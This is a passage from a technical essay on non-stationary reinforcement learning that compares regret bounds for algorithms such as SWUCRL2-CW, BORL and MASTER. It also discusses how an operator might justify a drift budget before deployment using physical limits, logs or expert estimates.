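where $J$ is a setting of the part of the algorithm that estimates the drift. The paper describes the overall rate as $T^{2/3}$, but the formula doesn't support that. Increasing $J$ shrinks the first term and enlarges the second, and for a fixed $V$ the best compromise is $J = T^{3/5}$, which gives $T^{4/5}$.

### What the average-reward benchmark measures

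Cheung and colleagues use a benchmark that sums $\rho_t^*$ over all steps, where $\rho_t^*$ is the best average reward achievable if the rewards and transition probabilities at step $t$ stayed fixed forever. Because they can change between steps in the real sequence, this sum can differ from the most that any policy could earn.

A small example, not from a paper, shows that the benchmark can be lower or higher than the achievable reward. A process has two states and one action, which always moves it to the other state. On odd steps the first state gives a reward of 1 and the second gives 0, and on even steps the rewards are swapped. If the rewards were frozen at any step, the process would collect 1 on half the steps, so the benchmark is $T/2$. If the process starts in the first state, it collects 1 at every step, and its regret is $-T/2$. If it starts in the second state, it collects nothing,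 and its regret is $T/2$ even though only one action was available.

The rewards in this example change completely at every step. Cheung and colleagues' Proposition 1 shows that the benchmark cannot fall far below the best achievable reward when variation is small. Provided that $T \ge B_r + 2D_{\max}B_p > 0$,

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\rho_t^* \;\ge\; \max_{\Pi}\ \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(s_t,a_t)\Bigr] - 4(D_{\max}+1)\sqrt{(B_r + 2D_{\max}B_p)\,T},$$

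where the maximum is over all policies $\Pi$ that use only the past and the current state. Without such a result, a learner could have low regret simply because the benchmark was too easy. The error grows only as $\sqrt T$ for fixed budgets, and Cheung and colleagues note that it is smaller than their regret bounds, so it does not change the rate. They prefer this benchmark because it splits into separate sums for separate intervals. The true optimum doesn't, since an action in one interval affects the state at the start of the next.

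For the machine with $B_p = 0.4$, constant rewards and a diameter of 10, the error term at 10,000 steps is about 12,400. No policy can earn more than 10,000, so the proposition gives no information for a run of this length. It becomes informative at about 15,500 steps.

### How long a run must be

The same check is possible for the regret bounds. The SWUCRL2-CW rate for two states, two actions per state, a diameter of 10 and a budget of 0.4, with constants and logarithms dropped, is

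$$2^{2/3} \times 2^{1/2} \times 10 \times 0.4^{1/4} \times 10{,}000^{3/4} \approx 17{,}900.$$

Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the largest possible regret over 10,000 steps is 10,000. The expression falls below $T$ only beyond roughly 100,000 steps, and it falls to a tenth of $T$ only at about a billion, assuming that total drift is still no more than 0.4. (The broken machine has only one action, so the average is really 1.5 per state. That lowers the figure to about 15,500 and the crossing point to about 57,000 steps.)

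Actual losses on the machine would be far smaller. If $q$ rises evenly from 0.10 to 0.30 over 10,000 steps, always running at full speed has a regret of about 39. Even choosing the worse speed at every step would give a regret of only about 430.

Restoring the constants makes the comparison worse. The explicit bound of Ortner and colleagues has the better exponent of 2/3, but for the same problem, with a 5% chance of failure, it is about 5.3 million. It doesn't fall below $T$ until around seven trillion steps. Gerogiannis and colleagues found by a similar calculation that MASTER's bound exceeds $T$ for all runs of up to $4 \times 10^{14}$ steps.

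The bounds cover the hardest problem within the budget, and their proofs add up many cautious estimates, so the algorithms may perform better than their bounds guarantee. But a small proven rate isn't evidence of good performance. Nonaka and colleagues found a significant gap between RestartQ-UCB's near-optimal bound and its test results, and noted that most MDPs have structure that an algorithm could exploit.

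### What a sum of losses leaves out

Suppose a learner has a useful bound, such as a regret of at most 500 over 10,000 steps. The bound would still allow it to earn 0.05 less than the benchmark at every step, or to earn nothing for 500 steps in a row while the benchmark earned 1 at each.

A designer can make a breakdown count for more by lowering its reward, but this also weakens the guarantee. If a step at full speed has reward 1 and a breakdown has reward −100, rewards range over 101 units, and a bound for rewards between 0 and 1 becomes 101 times as large.

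Exploration may do harm, and the assumptions of these theorems exclude the worst cases. This argument is an inference from the assumptions, not a result from a paper. Cheung and colleagues assume that the diameter is finite at every step, meaning that under each step's dynamics, some policy can get from any state to any other. They explain that the learner must visit every state, and try every action there, often enough to collect relevant data. If running at full speed could destroy the machine for good, the diameter would be infinite and the bound would be meaningless. Episodic problems assume that the fresh start after each episode undoes every mistake.

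Even mistakes that the learner can undo may add up to a large loss. By Hoeffding's inequality, estimating $q$ to within 0.05 with 95% confidence takes about 740 runs at full speed. If $q$ is 0.30, about 220 of those runs end in a breakdown. As the data age, the operator has to repeat at least some of the runs.

A robust plan is made before the run and requires no experimentation. If the uncertainty set allows $q$ to be at most 0.20, the plan to run at full speed guarantees a discounted value of about 83.5. Because the set is rectangular, this guarantee holds from every step at which the machine is working, so a good start cannot offset a bad period later. A bound on total regret does not guarantee such a minimum. Regret is also measured relative to the best policy, so if the dynamics deteriorate until even that policy earns almost nothing, a learner can have no regret and still earn almost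 nothing.

The robust guarantee holds only while $q$ stays inside the set, though, and does not limit the shortfall if $q$ leaves. A regret bound weakens more gradually when the dynamics drift more than assumed. For fixed settings of the window and widening, the drift terms in Cheung and colleagues' theorem grow in proportion to the actual variation, so three times the assumed drift at most triples the bound. Both guarantees concern expected or typical totals, so neither rules out an unlucky run.

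### Learners that avoid risk

One way to penalise unlucky runs is to change the objective. In *Non-stationary Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, Ding, Jin and Lavaei replace the expected return of an episode with

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\log \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\exp\Bigl(\beta \sum_{h=1}^{H} r_h\Bigr)\Bigr].$$

A negative $\beta$ makes the learner risk-averse and a positive $\beta$ makes it risk-seeking. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the value approaches the expected return. For example, if an episode has a return of 10 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise, its expected return is 9, but its value with $\beta = -1$ is about 2.3.

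This objective is related to robust planning. By a standard identity, its value for a negative $\beta$ is found by adding a penalty to the expected return and taking the minimum over all alternative distributions of what happens in the episode. The penalty is $1/|\beta|$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the alternative distribution differs from the true one. But the learner still aims for low total regret, so the objective protects against bad luck within an episode but not against a run of bad episodes after a change.

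For $M$ episodes and a known budget $B$, the model-based algorithm Restart-RSMB has regret of order

$$e^{|\beta|H}\, S^{2/3} A^{1/3} H^2 B^{1/3} M^{2/3}.$$

The powers of the budget and the number of episodes are the same as without risk aversion. The new objective adds the exponential factor, which is about 22,000 when $|\beta|H = 10$. The paper's lower bound has a factor of $(e^{2|\beta|H/3} - 1)/|\beta|$, so some exponential growth is unavoidable. The paper calls its algorithms near-optimal, which is right for the powers of $A$, $B$ and $M$, but the gap between the exponential factors in the upper and lower bounds grows exponentially with $|\beta|H$.

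A designer who knows the variation budget can set the restart schedule for Restart-RSMB before deciding how cautious to be. The algorithm restarts every $M^{2/3}B^{-2/3}S^{2/3}A^{1/3}$ episodes, which doesn't depend on the risk parameter $\beta$. The regret still depends heavily on $\beta$.

If the budget is unknown, the separation no longer holds. The algorithm then has to detect drift by comparing the rewards it receives with those expected in a stationary environment. The exponential is applied to both, so the same change in the dynamics can look large for one value of $\beta$ and small for another.

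### The cost of recomputing a plan

Regret measures lost reward but not computing time, and a learner that adapts to drift has to replan repeatedly. In *The complexity of non-stationary reinforcement learning*, Papadimitriou and Peng (2023) ask how much computation a planner needs to update its solution to a finite-horizon MDP after a small change. The planner knows exactly what has changed, so the problem involves only planning and no learning.

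In their model, each change affects one state-action pair and moves probability from one next state to another. The planner must accurately track the best value from the starting state. They prove that over a long sequence of changes, no algorithm can average much less than $S \times A \times H$ time per change, roughly the number of entries in the whole problem. A faster algorithm would sometimes fail to tell whether the best value ever reaches $H/4$ or always stays below $H/100$.

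The proof turns a hard problem about sets into a changing MDP. The problem is to tell, given two large collections of sets, whether some set in one collection contains a set from the other or all the overlaps are tiny. The MDP has a high value at some point only in the first case, so a planner that updated quickly would also solve the set problem quickly.

This result depends on the strong exponential time hypothesis, an unproven conjecture that is stronger than P ≠ NP. The hypothesis is roughly that no algorithm for satisfying logical formulas can do much better in general than trying every combination of values. The result describes the worst case, and Papadimitriou and Peng present it as a warning rather than a conclusion about practical problems. Adding a new action is much easier than changing an existing one, and takes time polynomial in the horizon and the required accuracy.

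The changes are small in the sense that they are local, but they can be large in L1 distance. The construction moves all of a transition's probability from one next state to another, which is an L1 change of 2, the largest possible. The theorem therefore doesn't show that slow drift is hard to follow.

A variation budget limits how often a planner needs to recompute its values. The derivation here is not from a paper, but it uses a result from Mao and colleagues, who show that optimal values in two episodes differ by at most $\Delta_r + H\Delta_p$, where $\Delta_r$ and $\Delta_p$ are the variation in rewards and transitions between them. If the drift is known, the planner can keep its old values until this quantity reaches the acceptable error. With constant rewards, $H = 10$, a total $\Delta_p$ of 0.4 and an acceptable error of 0.1, it needs to re-solve the problem at most 40 times, however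 many episodes there are.

Papadimitriou and Peng suggest that restarting may be better than updating. Their theorem supports restarting the computation, but not discarding the data. After a change, a planner can solve the whole problem from scratch and still use every past observation that remains relevant.

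## Can an algorithm manage without knowing the budget?

Several online learning algorithms do not need to know the variation budget, and some still have regret bounds with the best known powers of the budget and $T$. They either try different settings during a run or restart when their rewards suggest that the environment has changed. MASTER, the best-known algorithm of the second kind, has an excellent regret rate, but its tests cannot detect any change in a run of realistic length.

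The crudest option is to run SWUCRL2-CW as if the budget were 1. Cheung and colleagues show that a window of $S^{2/3}A^{1/2}\sqrt T$ steps and a widening of $\sqrt{W/T}$ then give regret of order

$$D_{\max}S^{2/3}A^{1/2}\,(B_r+B_p+1)\,T^{3/4}.$$

The exponent on the budget rises from 1/4 to 1, because the learner no longer shortens its window when there is more drift. This matters little if the drift is small. With a budget of 0.4, the factor is 1.4, compared with about 0.8 for a learner that knows the budget. With a budget of 80, the factor is 81, compared with 3 for the learner that knows it.

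### Letting a second learner choose the settings

Bandit-over-Reinforcement Learning (BORL), also from Cheung and colleagues, finds the settings by trial and error. It divides the run into blocks of about $3S^{2/3}\sqrt{AT}$ steps and restarts SWUCRL2-CW in each one, with a window and a widening taken from a short list. A second learner treats each pair of settings as a slot machine in a bandit problem and the total reward of a block as its payout. Pairs that have paid well become more likely to run in the next block, though every pair keeps some chance. With high probability, the regret is of order

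$$D_{\max}S^{2/3}A^{1/2}\,(B_r+B_p+1)^{1/4}\,T^{3/4},$$

so the power of the budget is back to 1/4.

A rough argument (a reconstruction, not the paper's proof) explains the choice of block length. With blocks of $m$ steps, a bandit algorithm that chooses among $J$ pairs loses about $m\sqrt{J\,T/m} = \sqrt{JmT}$ compared with always using the best pair. If $m$ is proportional to $\sqrt T$, this loss is of order $T^{3/4}$, the same as SWUCRL2-CW's own regret. Shorter blocks would reduce this loss but rule out the long windows that suit slow drift. When the budget is below 1/9, the ideal window is already longer than a block, which is why the bound contains $B_r+B_p+1$ and stays at $T^{3/4}$ even if nothing drifts, when UCRL2 would achieve $\sqrt T$.

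Each block also starts in whatever state the previous one ended in. A pair of settings that runs the machine at full speed may leave it broken for the next pair, so the reward of a block depends partly on earlier choices. EXP3, a standard algorithm for bandits with adversarial payouts, has a guarantee for payouts that nature fixes in advance, which is not the case here. Cheung and colleagues therefore use EXP3.P, a variant that also copes with payouts that react to the learner's past choices. The proof can then compare BORL with a fixed pair that starts each block from the state BORL actually reached. That is enough because SWUCRL2-CW's regret bound holds from any starting state. (This last step is also a reconstruction.)

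The published formulas are practical only for very long runs. For two states and two actions over 10,000 steps, they give 15 blocks and 42 pairs of settings, so BORL can't try every pair even once. The formula for the probability of picking a pair purely at random gives a value above 1, and at ten million steps it still gives 0.97. In the 5,000-step simulation where BORL did well, the same formulas give 11 blocks and 35 pairs. If Cheung and colleagues used them, BORL can hardly have learned which pair was best, and many of the pairs probably worked reasonably well.

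Tuning is difficult because the second learner observes only how the chosen pair performed. *Dynamic Regret of Adversarial MDPs with Unknown Transition and Linear Function Approximation* (Li, Zhao and Zhou, 2024) studies a problem where tuning is much easier. The transition kernel is unknown but fixed, only the losses change, and the learner observes the whole loss function after each episode. It can therefore estimate how every candidate would have performed, including those it did not use. The algorithm runs a pool of learners with different step sizes and gives more weight to those with lower estimated losses. The size of the pool grows only as $\log T$. The regret depends optimally on the number of episodes and the amount of change, which the algorithm does not need as an input. However, this amount measures change in the benchmark policies, and the result does not cover drifting dynamics.

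Double-Restart Q-UCB, from Mao and colleagues, applies BORL's idea to restarts. One layer of restarts discards old data, as in RestartQ-UCB, while the other lets the algorithm learn the variation budget as it runs. The regret bound is that of RestartQ-UCB plus a term of order $H^{3/4}T^{3/4}$. Ignoring constants, the extra term is larger than the original bound when $T$ exceeds $(SA)^4H^3\Delta^4$. With four state-action pairs and episodes of ten steps, that happens after 256,000 steps if the budget is 1 and after about 66 million if it is 4. Not knowing the budget therefore increases the bound most noticeably when there is little drift.

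### How MASTER looks for change

MASTER, from *Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge*, is a wrapper around an existing algorithm for fixed dynamics, called the base algorithm. In each round (an episode in episodic problems, a step otherwise), the base algorithm must produce an optimistic estimate $g_t$ of the best achievable reward. If nothing drifts, then with high probability the estimate is never below the best achievable reward, and over $t$ rounds it exceeds the reward received by at most $\rho(t)$ on average, where $\rho(t)$ typically shrinks as $1/\sqrt t$.

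Drift can break either of these. If the operator runs the machine at full speed and $q$ jumps from 0.10 to 0.30, the average reward falls while the estimate stays high, so the operator can detect the change from its own records. If $q$ instead falls from 0.30 to 0.10 while the operator is stuck at low speed, it can't detect the change from those records. A fresh copy of the base algorithm has no data against full speed, so it will try full speed again.

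MASTER therefore starts copies at random, on several time scales. It works in blocks of $2^n$ rounds. For each $m$ from $n$ down to 0, it divides the block into intervals of $2^m$ rounds and starts a new copy in each interval with probability $\rho(2^n)/\rho(2^m)$. When $\rho(t)$ is proportional to $1/\sqrt t$, a block of 1,024 rounds has one copy that spans the whole block and, on average, two copies of 256 rounds, eight of 16 rounds and 32 of a single round, along with copies of the lengths in between. Only the shortest copy scheduled for a given round acts and learns, and the others pause until it finishes. Short copies can reveal only large changes, but they do so quickly because they never pause for longer ones.

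Two tests look for evidence of change. Let $U_t$ be the lowest estimate so far in the block, and let

$$\hat\rho(k) = 6(\log_2 T+1)\log(T/\delta)\,\rho(k)$$

be an enlarged error allowance, where $\delta$ is the permitted probability of failure. Test 1 applies whenever a copy finishes. It signals a change if the average reward over that copy's interval of $2^m$ rounds satisfies

$$\text{average reward} \;\ge\; U_t + 9\hat\rho(2^m).$$

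With fixed dynamics, the learner should not earn much more than its lowest estimate, so this would reveal an improvement such as the fall in $q$. Test 2 applies in every round and looks for deterioration. It signals a change if, over the $k$ rounds since the block began,

$$\text{average of } (g - \text{reward}) \;\ge\; 3\hat\rho(k).$$

When either test signals a change, MASTER discards everything it has learned and starts again with a block of one round. If a block ends without a signal, the next block is twice as long.

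### What MASTER guarantees

Leaving out factors for the size of the problem, the regret for bandits and episodic MDPs is of order

$$\min\bigl\{\sqrt{LT},\ \Delta^{1/3}T^{2/3}+\sqrt T\bigr\},$$

where $L$ is the number of stationary stretches (one more than the number of changes) and $\Delta$ is the total variation. MASTER needs to know neither.

We can derive these rates roughly by dividing the run into $\ell$ stretches, each with so little drift that the base algorithm works almost as well as with fixed dynamics. The total loss is then about $\sqrt{\ell T}$. With abrupt changes, $\ell = L$. With gradual drift, the base algorithm can tolerate a variation of about $1/\sqrt k$ over a stretch of $k$ rounds, so the budget allows roughly $\Delta\sqrt k$ stretches. Setting this equal to $T/k$, the number of stretches in the run, gives $\ell = \Delta^{2/3}T^{1/3}$ and a loss of $\Delta^{1/3}T^{2/3}$.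 The algorithm doesn't need to find this division, which is used only in the proof.

The $\sqrt{LT}$ rate was new for MDPs even when the learner knew $L$. With $L = 10$ stretches and $T = 10^6$ rounds, it gives about 3,200, compared with about 21,500 for $L^{1/3}T^{2/3}$, the best rate for fixed windows and scheduled restarts, which keep discarding good data even when the dynamics aren't changing.

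MASTER also avoids the error that Touati and Vincent found in analyses of regression under drift, because its base algorithm only has to work while the drift is small. For linear MDPs, MASTER's bound is of order $\Delta^{1/3}T^{2/3}$, compared with $\Delta^{1/4}T^{3/4}$ for OPT-WLSVI. For ordinary episodic MDPs, its bound doesn't have the extra $T^{3/4}$ term of Double-Restart Q-UCB, but it grows as $H^{5/3}$ instead of $H$, a difference of a factor of about 22 for episodes of 100 steps. Mao and colleagues point out that MASTER uses a lot of memory, since it has to maintain many copies of the base algorithm and switch among them.

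MDPs without episodes or discounting need a special base algorithm. Unlike SWUCRL2-CW, it starts with almost no confidence widening and doubles it until the state values in the optimistic model differ by at most $2\bar D$, where $\bar D$ is an assumed upper bound on the diameter. If the total widening becomes too large, the algorithm infers drift and restarts. With $D_{\max}$ as an input, the learner then gets both rates without needing $L$ or $\Delta$.

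A learner that doesn't know $D_{\max}$ can get one of the two rates if it knows $L$ or $\Delta$. It starts with a low guess for $\bar D$ and doubles it whenever it has restarted more often than drift of that size could explain. If the learner knows none of the three, the paper uses BORL, which adds a term of order $D_{\max}(S^2A)^{1/4}T^{3/4}$. The paper leaves open whether a better algorithm could avoid this term.

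Knowing $D_{\max}$ also means knowing something about future drift. The machine's diameter is $1/q$, the expected time until running at full speed breaks it. The diameter is 10 when $q$ is 0.10 and would be 50 if $q$ fell to 0.02, so an operator who sets $D_{\max}$ to 10 assumes that $q$ will never fall below 0.10.

### Why the tests do not trigger

Gerogiannis and colleagues put the constants back into MASTER's tests. Rewards and estimates lie between 0 and 1, so the observed difference can never exceed 1. MASTER also requires $\rho(t)$ to be at least $1/\sqrt t$, so even for a copy that runs for all $T$ rounds, the margin in Test 1 is more than

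$$\frac{54(\log_2 T+1)\log T}{\sqrt T}.$$

This stays above 1 until $T$ reaches about 1.24 billion, so Test 1 cannot signal a change in any shorter run. Gerogiannis and colleagues put the minimum at 143 billion rounds for just two options, using the settings the MASTER paper proposes for bandits. If the observed difference can't exceed 0.1, the minimum is about 313 billion even under the most favourable settings.

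The paper gives a minimum of 1.24 billion rounds for both tests, but Test 2's margin is only a third as large. By the same calculation (not in the paper), Test 2 could signal a change in runs of about 80 million rounds or more. That is still far too long for most uses, and it does not help an operator stuck at low speed. When $q$ falls from 0.30 to 0.10, full speed becomes better by 0.109 per step. Test 1 could detect a difference of that size only in a run of more than 250 billion steps.

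Without working tests, MASTER only starts copies at random and resumes old ones, which Gerogiannis and colleagues compare to random restarting with some memory. Its regret bound exceeds $T$ for runs of up to $4\times10^{14}$ rounds because the bound depends on the same cautious margins.

They also simulated MASTER on bandits with five options and abrupt changes, for up to 100,000 rounds and 4,000 runs per setting. The main competitors run an ordinary bandit algorithm and restart it when a statistical test raises an alarm. They use quickest change detection tests, which are designed to raise an alarm soon after a change while limiting false alarms. In one version of the problem, each change shifted the average payouts of some options by 0.1 to 0.4. In the other, the worst option became the best, but by a margin of only 0.005 to 0.05.

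The table gives the average number of changes that each method declared in 100,000 rounds, when the true changes were evenly spaced. GLRklUCB is an earlier detection-based method that Gerogiannis and colleagues regard as the state of the art.

| True changes | MASTER | GLRklUCB, larger changes | GLRklUCB, smaller changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 8.3 | 1.2 |
| 101 | 0 | 69.5 | 21.5 |
| 3,163 | 0 | 98.5 | 148.4 |

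MASTER never declared a change in any setting. On the problem with larger changes, its regret was close to that of an algorithm that restarted with a 5% chance in every round. The detection-based methods had the lowest regret overall, even though they missed most of the smaller changes. Missing a change of 0.005 adds little regret, so a method can have low regret despite a low detection rate.

These simulations are good evidence against MASTER in short runs, but they show less about what should replace it. Every change was abrupt, which suits a detector, whereas gradual drift has no single moment for it to find. The existing guarantee for GLRklUCB with changes at fixed times also assumes that they are not too close together. GLRklUCB uses forced exploration as well, meaning that it deliberately samples options its bandit algorithm would not have chosen, so that it can notice when they improve.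 Two simpler methods without forced exploration did even better on the larger changes. (To simplify the comparison, Gerogiannis and colleagues also ran MASTER with a fixed block length instead of blocks that double.)

Changes would probably be harder to detect in an MDP than in a bandit problem. A bandit learner can check any option at any time, while an MDP learner must first reach the right state, and a change in the dynamics may show up only in which states follow. Gerogiannis and colleagues suggest extending detection-based restarts beyond bandits as future work.

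### What adaptation costs in theory

MASTER's constants might be a flaw of that algorithm alone. But Zhang shows that in bandits whose rewards have little noise, not knowing the budget can raise the best regret any algorithm can achieve.

Suppose $A$ options have noiseless rewards. If a learner knows that the rewards will never change, it can try each option once and keep the best, for a regret of at most $A$. If it knows instead that the budget is $B \ge 1$, it must keep checking the other options, and the lowest worst-case regret it can achieve over a long run of $T$ steps is of order $\sqrt{ABT}$. A learner that doesn't know which case it faces must decide how much reward to give up to check the other options.

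Zhang works out this trade-off exactly, up to constants, for a family of problems in which at most one of the $n = A-1$ other options improves. The learner knows the size of the gap, $g$, but not which option will improve or when. If its regret must stay below $r$ when nothing changes, then its worst regret when something does change is of order

$$\min\Bigl\{gT,\ \ g\sqrt{nT} + \frac{g^2nT}{r+gn}\Bigr\}.$$

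The fraction follows from how often the learner can check each option. Each check adds about $g$ to the regret, so if checking may add $r$ in total, the learner can make about $r/g$ checks, or one of each option every $gnT/r$ rounds. An improvement can go unnoticed for about that long, adding $g$ to the regret each round. With one other option, a gap of 0.1 and 10,000 rounds, the formula gives a regret of about 20 if checking may add 10, about 100 if it may add 1, and 1,000 if it may add nothing.

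No single policy can match the best rate for every budget. Any single policy must do worse for some budgets than a policy that knew the budget, by a factor of order $(T/A)^{1/4}$. With $A = 2$ options and $T = 10{,}000$ rounds, this factor is about 8, ignoring constants.

MASTER's guarantee is consistent with this, because it allows regret of order $\sqrt T$ even when nothing drifts. In Zhang's formula, setting $r = \sqrt{AT}$ and $g = 1$ gives worst-case regret also of order $\sqrt{AT}$, so the allowed regret already covers what the checks add. (This comparison is not from either paper.) Adapting to an unknown budget adds noticeable regret only when a learner that knew the budget could have done much better than $\sqrt T$. Zhang leaves open the general problem of adapting when noise is low.

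Zhang's results concern only bandits, so applying them to MDPs requires some inference. The lower bounds still hold, because a bandit is an MDP with one state and an algorithm for all MDPs must also handle bandits. The matching algorithms don't carry over to MDPs. They reduce regret by permanently discarding options that start too far behind to catch up within the budget, and they can check any remaining option in one round. An MDP learner may need up to $D_{\max}$ steps on average to reach the state it wants to check. A small change in the transition probabilities can also change the best average reward by up to $D_{\max}$ times as much, so the learner could safely discard far fewer actions. Transitions can also be random even when rewards are noiseless. The machine's reward depends only on its state and speed, but its breakdowns are still random.

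### What "parameter-free" leaves out

Papers call algorithms such as BORL parameter-free because they don't need a variation budget as input. These algorithms still need other inputs, such as the numbers of states and actions and sometimes the diameter. Their guarantees also still depend on the budget, which here means the amount of drift that actually occurs.

If that drift never slows down, the guarantee is no better than before. The machine whose $q$ climbs from 0.10 to 0.30 and back every 10,000 steps uses 0.00008 of variation per step. For two states, two actions and a known diameter of 10, the main term of MASTER's bound, without constants, is

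$$D_{\max}S^{2/3}A^{1/3}\Bigl(\frac{\Delta}{T}\Bigr)^{1/3} \approx 20 \times 0.00008^{1/3} \approx 0.86$$

per step, however long the run lasts. The best policy never averages more than 0.91 per step, so a learner could satisfy this bound while earning almost nothing.

An operator who wants a numerical performance guarantee before the run begins still has to assume a limit on drift. Neither of MASTER's tests can signal a change within 10,000 steps, so a run of that length without a restart would not be evidence that the assumption holds.

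## Can a drift budget be justified before deployment?

An operator can sometimes justify a drift budget before deployment, though usually only roughly. Physical knowledge can limit how fast the dynamics change, or how far they change in total if they only get worse. Historical logs can show that a proposed budget is too small, but not that it is large enough. A rough budget is often good enough to tune an online learner, because regret bounds change slowly with the budget, but it is less useful for a robust plan. All of this evidence is weaker if the environment responds to the agent.

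### Physical and engineering limits

Ornik and Topcu's constrained estimate needs a limit on how much the dynamics can change in each step. For an agent on a long mission, such as a planetary rover, they suggest taking this limit from earlier studies of what changes the environment, such as wind or temperature.

In the paper's balloon simulation, the wind turns by 2 to 4 degrees per time step, and the balloon moves to one of four neighbouring cells. A flight model converts the wind's direction into the probability of each move. That model implies that a 4-degree turn changes any one probability by at most about 0.037, which fits the paper's range of 0.01 to 0.04. The physical limit applies to the wind, so the limit on the probabilities is only as reliable as the flight model.

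Ornik and Topcu deliberately tried an assumed limit of 0.03, which was sometimes too small, as well as a correct one of 0.05. This moderate mistake did no visible harm here, since the largest error in the estimated probabilities, averaged over time, was 0.21 with either limit, compared with 0.40 for ordinary counting.

Physical knowledge of this kind gives a limit on drift per step. Multiplying that limit by the run length $T$ gives a budget that grows in proportion to $T$, so the bound on regret per step doesn't shrink as the run gets longer. For the machine, a limit of 0.00004 per step gives a budget of 0.4 over 10,000 steps and 4 over 100,000.

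Justifying a fixed budget requires a reason to expect the drift to stop or slow down. One-way wear is one such reason, though this argument is not from a paper. If $q$ can rise from 0.10 but never fall, and never exceeds 0.30, its total variation is at most 0.4 however long the machine runs. Even without the upper limit of 0.30, the total can't exceed 1.8, because $q$ is a probability. Maintenance weakens the argument because each overhaul that returns $q$ to 0.10 may add 0.4 for the repair and another 0.4 for the wear that follows, so ten overhauls raise the budget to 8.4.

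### What logs can and cannot show

Random error badly biases the estimate of variation obtained by dividing a log into blocks, estimating the dynamics in each block and adding up the changes. Suppose the log covers 10,000 visits to the machine's full-speed pair, divided into 100 blocks of 100, and $q$ is always 0.10. The estimate of $q$ from each block has a standard error of 0.03, so two neighbouring estimates differ by about 0.034 on average, or 0.068 in L1 distance. The 99 differences add up to about 6.7, although the true variation is zero.

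The table gives the expected result of the same calculation for three histories.

| History of $q$ | True variation | Estimate from blocks of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Constant at 0.10 | 0 | 6.7 |
| Even rise from 0.10 to 0.30 | 0.4 | 8.8 |
| Switches between 0.10 and 0.30 every 50 visits | about 80 | 8.7 |

The two estimates are almost the same, but the one for the slow rise is far too high and the one for the rapid switching is far too low. Every block of the switching machine contains 50 visits at each value, so the block average is always 0.20 and doesn't show the switching.

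Changing the block length reduces one error but increases the other. With blocks of ten visits, the constant machine appears to have a variation of about 200. Blocks of 1,000 reduce this to about 0.2, but they would hide slower switching than shorter blocks do. Subtracting the expected noise doesn't solve the problem either, because with blocks of 100 and a constant $q$, the sum still varies by about 0.6 from one log to another, more than the whole variation of the slow rise.

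Some drift leaves no trace in a log. Suppose nature redraws $q$ before every visit, setting it to 0 or 0.20 with equal probability. Each visit then has an independent 0.10 chance of a breakdown, exactly as if $q$ were constant at 0.10. The true variation is about 2,000 in the first case and zero in the second, but no analysis of the breakdowns can tell them apart. This drift would do a learner little harm, since nobody could exploit it, but the budget in the theorem still has to include it.

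Logs are more useful for finding a lower limit on drift. If the averages of two long blocks differ by clearly more than sampling error allows, the dynamics must have changed by at least the excess, and an operator can reject any smaller budget. Finding no such difference doesn't show that a budget is large enough.

Logs also cover only the state-action pairs the agent visited, while the budget depends on the largest change over all pairs. An operator who always ran the machine at low speed has no record of $q$. Ornik and Topcu note that when an agent hasn't visited a pair for a long time, any method will estimate its transition probabilities wrongly, because the dynamics have changed since the last visit. Their own method can then return any probabilities within the assumed limit on drift.

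Inventory records have a similar gap. Take a shop with room for 30 items that has always started the day with ten, and suppose that average daily demand rises from 15 to 25, following a Poisson distribution. The shop sold out on about 93% of days before the rise and sells out on nearly all of them afterwards. In the logged data, the distribution of closing stock changes by about 0.14 in L1 distance. For a shop that started the day with 30 items, it would have changed by about 1.48. The budget must allow for the larger change, which the log doesn't contain. (These figures are calculated for this example.)

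Even a perfect log covers only past runs. If ten earlier runs had no sudden jump, an operator who sets the budget from those runs does not allow for one. But if each run has the same independent chance of a jump, that chance could still be as high as 26% at the 95% confidence level.

### Asking an expert

Cheung and colleagues list epidemic control, health care and inventory management among the uses of their framework. Their used-car auction example gives good reasons to expect drift, but no figure for the budget. In such cases, an operator may have to rely on people who know the market for an estimate.

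Few experts could estimate the sum of the largest L1 changes over 10,000 steps, but they might be able to say how far a quantity can move and how often it changes direction, which is enough to calculate a budget. Suppose an engineer expects $q$ to stay between 0.10 and 0.30 and to reverse direction at most five times. The path then has at most six one-way stretches, each with an L1 variation of at most 0.4, for a total of 2.4. If four parts of the system drift separately like this, the total could reach 9.6, because their changes may fall at different steps.

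This lets others question an expert's judgement, but doesn't make the judgement reliable. The budget depends heavily on the number of reversals, and small, frequent ones are easy to overlook. With 50 reversals, the budget for one part rises from 2.4 to 20.4. Whether an error of that size matters depends on what the operator uses the budget for.

### What a wrong budget costs a learner

Many of the regret bounds for sliding windows have the form

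$$\frac{cT}{\sqrt W} + BW,$$

where the first term is sampling error, the second is outdated data, and $c$ depends on the size of the problem. The derivation here is not from a paper. The bound is smallest when $W = (cT/2B)^{2/3}$, where the first term is twice the second. If the operator sets the window for a budget of $kB$ when the true budget is $B$, the window is $k^{-2/3}$ times its best length, and the bound is larger than the best one by a factor of

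$$\frac{2k^{1/3} + k^{-2/3}}{3}.$$

| Size of the error | Budget set too low | Budget set too high |
|---|---|---|
| Factor of 2 | 1.06 | 1.05 |
| Factor of 8 | 1.67 | 1.42 |
| Factor of 100 | 7.3 | 3.1 |
| Factor of 1,000 | 33 | 6.7 |

If an expert's estimate is wrong by a factor of 8, such as 23 reversals of direction instead of two, the bound therefore increases by at most about two-thirds. Large overestimates increase the bound much less than equally large underestimates. An overestimate makes the learner discard useful data, and the extra sampling error grows only as the cube root of the factor by which the estimate is wrong. An underestimate makes the learner keep outdated data, and the resulting loss grows as that factor to the power of two-thirds.

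The difference is greater for SWUCRL2-CW, which also uses the budget to set its confidence widening. By the same reasoning, its bound grows as k^(1/4) when the budget is overestimated by a factor of k, and as k^(3/4) when it is underestimated by that factor. This explains why Cheung and colleagues' bound for blind tuning, which assumes a budget of 1, grows in proportion to the true budget. If the true budget is 1,000, the published bound for blind tuning is about 180 times as large as with the right settings. Assuming a budget of 1,000 when the true budget is 1 would increase the bound by a factor of only about 6.

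An overestimate also keeps the stated guarantee valid. If the operator assumes eight times the actual budget, the calculated bound is twice as large as necessary but still holds. A bound calculated from an underestimate is invalid, even if the learner happens to do well.

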